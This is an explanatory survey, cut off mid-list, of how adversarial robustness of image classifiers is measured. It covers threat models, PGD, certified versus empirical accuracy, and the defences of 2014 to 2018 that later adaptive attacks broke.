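# How evaluations of machine-learning defences overstate robustness: randomised defences, certified defences and the threat models they assume

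## Threat models, attacks and the two ways to measure robustness

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct outputs when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. By 2004, before modern neural networks, researchers had shown how to evade the simple linear classifiers in spam filters. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, reported the same weakness in deep networks that recognise images. A change to a photograph too slight for a person to notice could change the network's answer. Szegedy and colleagues called such altered inputs adversarial examples, a term still in use.

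Researchers have proposed defences ever since, and many have failed. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) describes a history of published defences that had been tested only against weak attackers and that stronger attacks then broke. Much of the trouble lies in how robustness is measured. Researchers can attack their own model and report how often the attacks fail, or they can prove mathematically that no attack of a certain kind will succeed. The two kinds of result mean different things, and both depend on what the researchers choose to let the attacker do.

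### The threat model

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. For example, an attacker with no limits could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, and "dog" would then be the correct label.

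The attacker's goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). Sometimes only one kind of error helps the attacker. For example, the author of a malicious program wants a detector to label it harmless, and gains nothing if the detector labels a harmless program malicious.

A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, and the whole defence. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs. NIST places grey-box attackers in between, such as one who knows a network's architecture but not its weights. For defences that use random numbers, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) assumes that the white-box attacker knows the distribution the numbers are drawn from, but not the draws themselves.

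The permitted changes form the perturbation set. An attack refutes a robustness claim only if it stays inside the set that the claim names. An adversarial example outside that set may still show that the defence has little practical value.

### Measuring the size of a change

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers in total. Each value is a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers usually rescale to the range 0 to 1. A perturbation is a second list of 3,072 numbers that the attacker adds to the original.

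A norm turns that list into a single size. The ℓ∞ norm ("l-infinity") is the largest change to any one value. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A norm bound is a limit, written ε, on this size. The CIFAR-10 experiments in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) use typical limits of both kinds, 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.25 in ℓ2.

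With an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255, the attacker may change all 3,072 values, each by up to 8 levels, or about 3% of the range. An ℓ2 bound of 0.25 limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. The attacker can then move a single value by almost 64 levels if the others stay fixed, but can move each value by little more than one level if all change equally. Moving every value by 8 levels produces an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, seven times the 0.25 limit. Neither bound's set of allowed changes contains the other's, so a robustness figure measured under one bound does not apply to the other.

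*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation of why a change of 8 levels out of 255 can matter. It starts from a simple linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Random noise changes this sum little, because the increases and decreases tend to cancel. An attacker can match the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, so that every change pushes the sum the same way. The sum then shifts by ε × m × n, where ε is the bound on each change, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. For a CIFAR-10 image and a bound of 8/255, the shift is about 96 times the average size of a weight. The paper argues that neural networks behave linearly enough to share this weakness, so an attack that needs very little computation should work on them, and it reports that such an attack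 did.

Researchers use norm bounds for convenience. Carlini and colleagues call this kind of threat model highly limited and a poor match for real attackers, who need not keep their changes small. They defend it because it makes robustness precise enough to study, and because a model that fails under small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. However, robustness to small norm-bounded changes does not imply robustness to realistic attacks.

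### Projected gradient descent

The usual test for an image defence is projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) put it at the centre of the field. PGD searches the perturbation set for the input with the highest loss, a number that grows as the model assigns less probability to the correct label. The search uses the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each input value, the direction of change that raises the loss. A white-box attacker can compute both the loss and its gradient. For an ℓ∞ bound, the procedure runs as follows.

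1. Start from a random point inside the perturbation set around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to all the input values.
3. Move every value by a fixed step α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Project: if a value has moved further than ε from its original, put it back at the limit. Keep it within the valid pixel range as well.
5. If the model now gives a wrong label, the attack has succeeded. Otherwise return to step 2, until the allotted number of steps runs out.

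Each round replaces δ with P(δ + α · sign(∇L(x + δ, y))), where δ is the perturbation, x the image, y its true label, L the loss, α the step size and P the projection. For example, a pixel with a value of 120 and a bound of 8 levels may range from 112 to 128. If the random start puts it at 125 and the gradient stays positive, steps of 2 take it to 127 and then 129, and the projection returns it to 128.

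Mądry and colleagues used PGD to build a defence as well as to test one. Their defence was adversarial training, which Goodfellow and colleagues had made practical with a one-step attack. The developer attacks the model throughout training and teaches it to classify the resulting adversarial examples correctly. This lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 95.2% on them after normal training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Newer robust models come closer to the accuracy of ordinary ones, but *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares the two groups, still describes the gap as substantial.

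The measured robustness of the adversarially trained network depended on how much effort the tester put into the attack. At a bound of 8 levels, the network classified 56.1% of test images correctly under the one-step attack, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. The network and the threat model were the same in all three tests.

Thorough attacks take a lot of computation, though. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) found that PGD typically fooled an undefended network for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, within three steps. Against defended models, some images need thousands of steps. The long-standing advice is to run at least 1,000, and by their count one such evaluation on ImageNet takes as many passes through the network as 100 rounds of training. They also noticed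 that PGD with a fixed step size often returns to a point it has already visited and then repeats the same loop forever. The tester can then stop that run without changing its result. A run from another starting point may still succeed. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues measured 93.2% accuracy with one 40-step run per image and 90.4% with twenty runs.

### Attackers who know the defence

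An attacker unaware of the defence tries existing attacks. An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is finalised, with knowledge of how the defence works. Carlini and colleagues regard resistance to the unaware attacker as a bare minimum and see no justification for studying that attacker as a threat model in its own right.

Carlini and colleagues appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule that cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century: assume that the opponent knows the design. Designs are hard to keep secret, but the owner of a cryptographic key can replace it after a leak, and an opponent cannot work it out by watching the system. Carlini and colleagues ask that any secret in a machine-learning defence have the same two properties. Random numbers that the defence draws afresh for each input are acceptable, but a single random vector that it adds to every output is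 not, because an attacker can compare the output with the expected one and subtract the difference.

Measured robustness depends heavily on what the attacker knows. When Mądry and colleagues tested their defended network on adversarial examples built against an ordinarily trained one, it classified about 86% correctly, close to its score on clean images. Against 20-step PGD with full access to the defended network, its accuracy was 45.8%. A defence that withstands white-box attackers also withstands black-box attackers, who have strictly less information, but a good black-box result supports no conclusion about white-box attackers.

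A white-box test is not necessarily adaptive. NIST's definition of white-box attacks includes adaptive ones, but a tester can have access to every weight of the model and still run PGD with default settings that other people tuned against other defences. If the defence disrupts the gradients that PGD follows, as several did in 2018, the attack fails even though the adversarial examples still exist. An adaptive tester investigates why the attack failed and changes it, for example by using a different loss or a search that needs no gradients.

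### Bounds from above and below

Evaluations would ideally measure true robust accuracy, which is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly both unchanged and under every change in the perturbation set. Trying every change is infeasible, and so is an exact calculation for most networks, so evaluations use two measurable quantities instead.

Empirical robust accuracy is the share of images still classified correctly after the attacks that somebody tried. It can only err upwards, because a better attack might fool the model on more images. Certified accuracy is the share for which a proof covers the whole perturbation set. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, for instance, one of the methods certifies an image only if the correct class provably keeps a lead over every other class. Certified accuracy can only err downwards, because a model may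 be robust on an image without anyone being able to prove it. Hence

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

Papers on certified training now often report both a lower and an upper bound on robust accuracy. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), for example, gives certified accuracy alongside accuracy under a standard suite of attacks, and notes that certified accuracy can never be the higher of the two.

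Suppose a classifier labels 100 test images correctly when nobody interferes. Attack A fools it on 40 of them and attack B on 38, and at least one of the two succeeds on 55. A certifier proves 25 images safe. The images then divide up like this:

| Outcome | Images |
|---|---|
| A and B both succeed | 23 |
| Only A succeeds | 17 |
| Only B succeeds | 15 |
| Both fail, no proof | 20 |
| Both fail, proof of robustness | 25 |

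Reporting only the stronger of the two attacks gives a robust accuracy of 60%. This overstates robustness, because a real attacker can try A on an image and then B. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend the per-image worst case, which counts an image as robust only if every attack fails on it and then averages over the images. This gives 45%. The true figure lies between 25% and 45%, because it is unknown whether the 20 images in the fourth row are robust.

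How much the per-image rule matters depends on how different the attacks are. In one experiment on a CIFAR-10 model, *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) reports 3,148 successes for PGD and 3,342 for its variant APGD. APGD's successes included all of PGD's, so combining the two added nothing to APGD's total.

True robust accuracy, the middle term of the inequality, is known for a few small networks. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, translated networks into exact optimisation problems. For each image, a solver can then either find an adversarial example or prove that none exists. One of their MNIST networks was tested at a very large ℓ∞ bound of 0.4. PGD gave a robust accuracy of 60.78%, an earlier proof method guaranteed 37.51%, and the exact figure was 51.02%. The attack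 had overstated robustness by nearly 10 points, and the earlier proof method had understated it by more than 13. With the same architecture and training method at a bound of 0.1, PGD was off by only 0.27 points.

PGD was most likely to miss an adversarial example when the nearest one lay close to the edge of the perturbation set. Tjeng and colleagues pointed out that someone could therefore train a network to push its adversarial examples towards that edge, making it look robust under PGD while it remained vulnerable within the bound.

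A single working attack inside the threat model therefore refutes a claim of robustness on that input, but no number of failed attacks can establish it, because the next attack may be better and because attacks often fail through correctable mistakes in how the tester ran them. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) argues that in computer security generally, people can observe that a system is insecure but never that it is secure. Herley had used a six-letter lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which did not show that nobody would ever guess it.

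A proof avoids this difficulty by assuming something about the attacker, as Herley also notes. For a certificate on images, the assumption is that the attacker's changes stay within the perturbation set. Rotating the picture by a few degrees usually changes many pixel values by far more than 8 levels, so the 25 proofs in the example do not apply to an attacker who does this.

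## The first defences and their authors' own tests, 2014–2017

In 2014, Shixiang Gu and Luca Rigazio proposed one of the first defences, a second network placed in front of the classifier and trained to remove noise. It removed much of the adversarial noise, but an attacker could still build adversarial examples against the two networks together, as Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues pointed out in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). They proposed defensive distillation, which changes only how the classifier is trained, not its architecture.

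### Defensive distillation

A classifier computes one score per class, called a logit, and its last layer, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. Distillation uses a softmax with an extra parameter, the temperature T:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit for class i and p_i is its probability. An ordinary softmax has a temperature of T = 1, and a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. With two classes and logits of 5 and 2, the probabilities are 95% and 5% at T = 1, but about 51% and 49% at T = 100. The defence has four steps.

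1. Train a network in the usual way, but with a high temperature.
2. Run it on the training images and record its probabilities as new, "soft" labels.
3. Train a second network of the same design on the soft labels, at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

Papernot and colleagues had two reasons to expect this to help. First, a badly written 7 might get a soft label of 60% "7" and 40% "1", which should keep the second network from becoming overconfident about such images. Second, for given logits, a higher temperature should shrink the gradients that attackers use, because the formula for how much each probability changes with each pixel contains the factor 1/T. They expected the network to stay less sensitive to pixel changes after the temperature returned to 1, but offered this as an intuition that needed further analysis.

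"Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks" tested defensive distillation with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which repeatedly picks the pixels that most favour the target class and sets them to an extreme value, up to a limit of 112 pixels. The test used 100 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and targeted all nine wrong classes for each image. On MNIST, the attack reached its target in 95.89% of attempts without distillation and in 0.45% with distillation at temperature T = 100. On CIFAR-10, the rate fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. Accuracy on clean images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points.

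Distillation also shrank the gradients. The average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images without distillation. Papernot and colleagues reported that JSMA had to change about 14% of the pixels in an MNIST image, up from 1.55%.

They acknowledged that other attacks might do better, but argued that distillation would not start an arms race, because the existing attacks were close to optimal against any model and it was unclear how an attacker could exploit knowledge of the defence. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that distillation also stopped the fast gradient sign method, the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues.

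### The re-test with a changed loss function

The same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, showed why the attacks had failed. A network trained at T = 100 learns to make its logits about 100 times larger so that it can still give confident answers. The average total size of the logits was 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. When the temperature goes back to 1, the logits are no longer divided by 100. Logits that would have been 5 and 2 are now 500 and 200, and the less likely class gets a probability of about 10⁻¹³⁰. A computer using 32-bit numbers stores both this probability and the gradient as zero.

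An attacker can undo this by dividing the logits by 100 before computing the gradient. The division doesn't change which logit is largest, so an image that fools the rescaled network also fools the real one. With this change and a slightly different rule for choosing pixels, JSMA reached its target on 96.4% of MNIST images and changed 36 pixels on average. The modified attack succeeded on 86% of images against an ordinary network, though Carlini and Wagner warned that the comparison was not entirely fair because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

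A month later, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, introduced a more general attack. It looks for the smallest change δ that makes the network choose a target class t, by minimising

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} Z(x′)_i − Z(x′)_t , −κ )

Z(x′)_i is the logit of class i. The function f measures how far the target class's logit is below the highest other logit, and stops decreasing once the target's logit is highest by a margin κ. The constant c balances the two goals, and the attack finds a good value for it by repeated trials. Because f uses logits instead of probabilities, its gradient does not vanish when the softmax probabilities are very close to 0 or 1. The search takes thousands of gradient steps.

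This ℓ2 attack and two variants for other norms succeeded against distilled networks on every image tested, for both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Distillation made the attacker's job slightly harder. When the target class was chosen at random, the average ℓ2 size of the change rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. But even 0.60 is equivalent to changing each colour value by less than 3 levels out of 255.

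Carlini and Wagner also repeated the temperature experiment. JSMA succeeded less often as the temperature rose from 1 to 100, which matched what Papernot and colleagues had found. But the distance to the adversarial examples found by the new attack had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05). Raising the temperature had made JSMA fail more often without making the network more robust.

The fast gradient sign method still failed after Carlini and Wagner rescaled the logits, and they could not explain why. But an attacker did not need the distilled network's gradients, because adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image built to fool one network also fools another. When Carlini and Wagner built examples on an ordinary network and required a large enough margin κ, all of them fooled the distilled network.

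### Gradient masking

Papernot, McDaniel and others reached a similar result in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016, revised 2017). Their attacker sends inputs to the target model, trains a substitute network on the labels it returns, and attacks the substitute. The fast gradient sign method failed when run directly on a distilled network, but examples built on the substitute fooled that network at every distillation temperature they tried.

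They used the term gradient masking for defences that leave a model without useful gradients but don't remove the inputs that fool it. Tramèr and colleagues credit the term to another 2016 paper from the same group. Masking can be unintentional, and a masked gradient can be zero, be too noisy or point the wrong way. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) treats obfuscated gradients, a term Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2018, as a special case of gradient masking.

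By May 2017, Papernot and McDaniel accepted in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) that attackers could evade the original defence, and they proposed a variant.

### Single-step adversarial training

Adversarial training also masked gradients when developers trained against a weak attack. One such attack, the fast gradient sign method, adds ε · sign(∇L) to the image, which is one full-size step of PGD without a random start. It needs only one gradient computation per image, so it was the practical choice for large datasets. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained an ImageNet network with single-step attacks and found that it resisted such attacks.

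In some experiments by Kurakin and colleagues, the network classified adversarial images more accurately than clean ones, an effect they called label leaking. The attack uses the correct label to compute how it changes the image, so the change contains clues to that label, and a network can learn to use them.

Their network remained vulnerable to multi-step attacks. These transferred less reliably between models, though, so they expected it to hold up against black-box attackers. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, tested this on the same network and measured these error rates at a bound of 16/256:

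| Attack | Ordinary network | After single-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| Single step, using the network's own gradient | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Single step, transferred from another network | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Two steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| Random step, then a single gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

An attacker did much better against the ordinary network with that network's own gradient than with a borrowed one, but the borrowed gradient worked better against the trained network. The random step in the last row uses half of the permitted change, and it helped the attacker more against the trained network than an extra gradient step did.

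Tramèr and colleagues explain this by noting that a network can lower its loss during single-step training in two ways. It can become robust, or it can change the gradients that the attack uses, so that the attack produces weak examples. They found that the trained network's loss curved sharply near each image, so the gradient there poorly predicted the loss further away. Distillation had made the gradients vanish, but here they were larger on average than in the ordinary network and pointed in directions that were unhelpful to the attack.

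Adding the random step to the training attack did not solve the problem. On MNIST, a network trained this way classified over 90% of images correctly under the attack used in training, but only 18.0% under PGD with 20 steps.

Tramèr and colleagues proposed training partly on adversarial examples built against other, fixed networks, whose gradients the new network cannot influence. This reduced the error under the worst transferred attack from 40.8% to 33.4%, but the new networks were still about as vulnerable to white-box iterative attacks as before. Many entrants in a 2017 competition on adversarial examples built on one of these networks. The winning defence averaged 95.3% accuracy over all the submitted attacks, but its accuracy was as low as 11.8% against some of them.

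### Ten ways to detect adversarial examples

Other researchers tried to detect and reject adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested all ten detection methods from the first seven papers to propose them. Three trained a second network or an extra output to spot attacks. Others looked for statistical differences between natural and adversarial images, or checked whether the classifier's answer stayed the same after blurring the image or randomly changing the network.

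Carlini and Wagner considered three attackers. The unaware attacker runs a strong attack on the classifier alone. The fully informed attacker has white-box access to both the classifier and the detector. The partly informed attacker knows the type of detector and how its developers trained it, but not its parameters or its exact training data.

Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their developers believed, even against an attacker who did not know a detector was in use. Many of the original tests had relied on the fast gradient sign method or JSMA, which were easier to detect than Carlini and Wagner's attack. A detector by Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel failed because of a quirk of MNIST. The unusual patterns it picked up in adversarial digits came mostly from the border pixels, which are nearly always zero in natural MNIST images and which attacks tend to alter. On CIFAR-10,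 the difference between natural and adversarial images disappeared.

The fully informed attacker evaded all ten. For detectors that used a second network, Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and the detector into one function with an eleventh class, "adversarial", which wins whenever the detector raises an alarm. They then ran their usual attack on the merged function, aiming for one of the ten ordinary classes. Five of the ten detectors gave no extra robustness, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Results for three detectors show how the choice of attack changed the picture:

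| Detector | Simple attacks detected | Strong attack by an unaware attacker | Fully informed attacker: average ℓ2 change, without and with the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class (MNIST) | Nearly 100% | 98.5% detected | 2.05 → 2.26 |
| Second network reading inner layers (CIFAR-10) | 99% | 81% detected, with 28% false alarms | 0.169 → 0.227 |
| Disagreement under dropout (MNIST) | 96% | 75% detected | 2.05 → 3.68 |

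The dropout detector, by Reuben Feinman and colleagues, held up best of the ten. It runs the classifier many times, switching off random parts of it each time, and rejects an image if the outputs vary too much. Carlini and Wagner first tried their merged function, but the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. They traced the failure to the loss, which again depended on softmax probabilities. They then fixed several random versions of the network and looked for an image that all of them misclassified, which succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 this needed changes about five times as large as before, though people still could not see them. Carlini and Wagner considered the dropout detector the only one they had not completely broken, and called randomisation the most promising direction for future work.

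To simulate the partly informed attacker, they trained their own copy of a defended model on separate data, created adversarial examples against the copy and tried them on the original. The attack succeeded 98% of the time against the extra-class detector, the same rate as against an unprotected network. It succeeded 90% of the time against the dropout detector, or 98% with changes 15% larger.

They advised testing defences with the strongest known iterative attacks, showing that an attacker who knows the defence also fails, and using harder datasets than MNIST. They also asked developers of detectors to report how often the detectors reject natural images, and to release their code, which was unavailable for seven of the ten methods. Most of the papers they examined had followed none of these recommendations.

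### Iterative attacks become the expected test

After these results, researchers gave little weight to resistance to single-step attacks and came to expect tests with iterative optimisation attacks such as PGD or Carlini and Wagner's. Training also changed, and *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (March 2018) treated adversarial training with PGD as the standard baseline. Each attack step adds a full gradient computation, and the paper's experiments used 53 parallel workers to apply the method to ImageNet.

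Most iterative attacks still depend on gradients. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) warns that defenders can mask these gradients without knowing it.

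## Defences that made gradients useless to the attacker, 2018

Once iterative attacks had become the expected test, researchers began to publish defences that appeared to withstand them. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues re-tested nine such defences with attacks adapted to each design. They found that seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients, which left the usual attacks with no useful gradient to follow but did not eliminate the adversarial examples.

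### Nine defences from one conference

The sample came from another leading conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which accepted 13 defence papers for 2018. Athalye and colleagues kept the nine that claimed robustness against white-box attackers without a proof. The papers they left out included two defences with proofs and one on ensemble adversarial training, for which Tramèr and colleagues claimed only black-box robustness. One of the nine, by Ma and colleagues, proposed a way to detect adversarial examples but did not present it as a full defence. Most of the papers devoted about half their length to evaluation, so a lack of effort does not explain the re-test results.

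Each attack stayed within the threat model of the paper it tested, with the same kind of images and the same limit on how much they could be changed, so a success refuted the paper's own claim and showed that the original tests had been too weak. Athalye and colleagues first reproduced the original results against the original attacks to check that the defences were working properly, and shared their findings with the papers' authors. Their own attacks ran for 100 to 10,000 steps. Because mistaking one breed of dog for another may mean little, their ImageNet attacks aimed for a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any error.

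The seven defences made gradients useless to the attacker in three ways. A shattered gradient is missing or wrong because some step of the defence is not smooth or is numerically unstable. A stochastic gradient changes between runs because the defence uses random numbers. A vanishing or exploding gradient becomes extremely small or large as it is propagated back through a very long computation. Earlier distilled and single-step-trained networks had masked their gradients as a by-product of training, but the design of these seven defences made masking inevitable.

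| Defence | Images | Limit on the change | Accuracy left | Gradient problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% | Shattered |
| Detection by local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 5% | Shattered |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | 0.005 (ℓ2) | 0% | Shattered, some also stochastic |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% | Stochastic |
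| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% | Stochastic |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 9% | Vanishing or exploding |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 0.005 (ℓ2) | 55% | Vanishing or exploding |
| Adversarial training with PGD | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 47% | None found |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 (ℓ∞) | 15% | None found |

An ℓ∞ limit of 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1 lets each pixel value change by about 8 levels out of 255. The ℓ2 limits are adjusted for image size. Where a paper proposed adding adversarial training to its defence, the table gives the result for the defence alone.

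Athalye and colleagues count the first six defences as completely broken and Defense-GAN as partly broken. They could not refute the claims for the last two. The 47% they measured for adversarial training is close to the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported. The claim for cascade adversarial training, which trains one network partly on adversarial examples built against another, was only 16%, because its developers had already run a strong attack. The two surviving claims were therefore modest compared with the 80% reported in the paper on thermometer encoding.

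### Shattered gradients

Thermometer encoding, by Buckman and colleagues, replaces each colour value with a list of ones and zeros, with a one for every threshold the value exceeds. With ten evenly spaced thresholds, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and so does 0.67. Most small changes to a pixel therefore leave the list unchanged, which makes the gradient zero. At a threshold, the list changes abruptly and the gradient does not exist. The encoding was meant to break up the nearly linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples.

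Buckman and colleagues designed an iterative attack that worked directly on the codes. When the attack was limited to 8 levels, a CIFAR-10 network with the encoding kept 50% accuracy, or 80% after adversarial training against the attack.

Athalye and colleagues used a technique they named backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Computing a gradient takes two passes through the network. The forward pass calculates the output layer by layer, and the backward pass works back from the loss to the pixels, using the slope of each layer on the way. BPDA runs the real defence on the forward pass. On the backward pass, it swaps the troublesome layer for a smooth function that gives similar outputs. Many defences clean up the image with some function g before passing it to a classifier f, and g(x) is close to x. The simplest substitute is then a function that returns its input unchanged,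 whose slope is 1. This gives

∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x = x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂)

In other words, the attacker cleans the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image and applies it to the original one.

Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest of eight evenly spaced levels, which are about 36 apart. Values of 119, 120 and 121 all become 109, so the true gradient at 120 is zero. With BPDA, the attacker checks whether the loss would rise if the classifier received a value slightly above 109. If so, the attacker keeps raising the pixel from 120. When it reaches 128, the rounded value jumps to 146, so raising the pixel by 8 raises the value the classifier receives by about 36.

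For thermometer encoding, the smooth substitute for the kth entry of the code is

τ̂(x)ₖ = min( max( x − k/l , 0 ), 1 )

where l is the number of thresholds. Its slope is 1 for every threshold below the pixel's value and 0 for the rest. With this substitute, the attack cut the accuracy of the encoded network to 1% at a limit of about 4 levels and to 0% at 8 levels. The adversarially trained version fell from 80% to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding. Its training had prepared it only for the weaker attack.

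Each BPDA gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps than usual. The smooth function must also replace the original only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used it on both passes, the attack became many times less effective against thermometer encoding and useless against PixelDefend.

The detector by Ma and colleagues measures local intrinsic dimensionality, which describes how an image's distances to its nearest neighbours inside the network are distributed. It tended to be higher for adversarial images. Their own adaptive attack, which penalised high values, never succeeded. The gradient of that penalty depends on which images are the nearest neighbours, and these change as the attack alters the image. Athalye and colleagues dropped the penalty and attacked the classifier alone, looking for images that it would mislabel with high confidence. The detector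 classified 97% of these as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

### Vanishing and exploding gradients

PixelDefend (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) tries to remove an attacker's changes from an image before the classifier receives it. It uses a PixelCNN, a network that estimates how probable each colour value is given the values before it. Song and colleagues found that adversarial images were usually much less probable under this model than natural ones. PixelDefend goes through the image one value at a time and replaces each with the most probable value within a set distance of the original. They reported that this raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 32% to 70% under the strongest attack they tried.

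A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so PixelDefend makes 3,072 choices in a row, each depending on the ones before. An attacker who differentiates through the whole chain has to multiply a very large number of slopes. Just 100 slopes of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003, and 100 slopes of 1.1 to almost 14,000. Song and colleagues had dismissed such an attack because of vanishing gradients and the amount of computation it needed. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to avoid differentiating through the chain, which they could do because a purified image is close to the original. Their attack reduced accuracy to 9% for a classifier that scored 95% on clean images. Putting PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier gave no more robustness than the classifier had alone.

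Defense-GAN, by Samangouei and colleagues, uses nearly the same idea but with a generator, a network G that turns a list of random numbers z into an image of a digit. For each input, the defence searches for the z whose image is closest to the input, then classifies G(z) instead. The search takes many steps of gradient descent from several starting points. Samangouei and colleagues attacked the defence by differentiating through this search and fooled their strongest model less than 5% of the time, even with no limit on how much the attack could change the input.

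The technique for this kind of defence is reparameterisation. If g is the long computation, the attacker looks for a smooth function h whose outputs g leaves alone, so that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. The attacker then writes the image as x = h(z) and searches over z, using the gradient of f(h(z)). The long computation drops out. Defense-GAN supplies a suitable h, the generator itself. To attack an image x, Athalye and colleagues minimised

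‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

where ℓ is small when the classifier gives a wrong label and c balances the two terms. The gradient passes through the generator only once. The search took 50,000 steps, or under a minute per image, and found an adversarial example every time, with changes about 1.5 times as large as an undefended classifier requires.

These images would defeat a version of Defense-GAN that always found the closest z. The real search is inexact and shifted the images enough to undo the attack, so Athalye and colleagues used BPDA instead. It succeeded 45% of the time, which left the 55% shown in the table. Because the generator can produce adversarial images, the remaining robustness comes from errors in the search, not from the principle of the defence.

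### Randomised defences

Carlini and Wagner had called randomisation the most promising direction in 2017, and several of the ICLR papers took it up. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) puts two random steps in front of an ImageNet classifier. The first enlarges the image from 299 × 299 pixels to a random size of up to 330 × 330. The second places it at a random position on a black square of 331 × 331 pixels. An image enlarged to r × r pixels has (332 − r)² possible positions, so there are 12,528 combinations of size and position.

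Xie and colleagues expected iterative attacks to fit one network so closely that a small shift would make them fail. They tested the defence against an attacker who ignored it, one who attacked a single fixed combination of size and position, and one who attacked 21 fixed combinations at once. The table shows the accuracy of one defended network, Inception-v3, on images it had originally classified correctly.

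| Attack | Defence ignored | 1 fixed combination | 21 fixed combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method, 10 levels | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
| Carlini and Wagner's iterative attack | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |

The iterative attack on 21 combinations reduced the network's accuracy to 0.6% on those 21, but the network still classified 62.9% of the images correctly when it drew new combinations. The attack had overfitted to the fixed set. Xie and colleagues wrote that an attack on all 12,528 combinations would be "computationally impossible" and might never converge. Combined with an adversarially trained network, their defence came second among 107 entries in the 2017 competition on adversarial examples.

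Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, put the randomness inside the network by randomly deleting some of the activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. They argued from game theory that the best strategy is generally random when one side's gain is the other's loss.

1. Give each activation a probability in proportion to its size, pⱼ = |hⱼ| / Σₖ |hₖ|.
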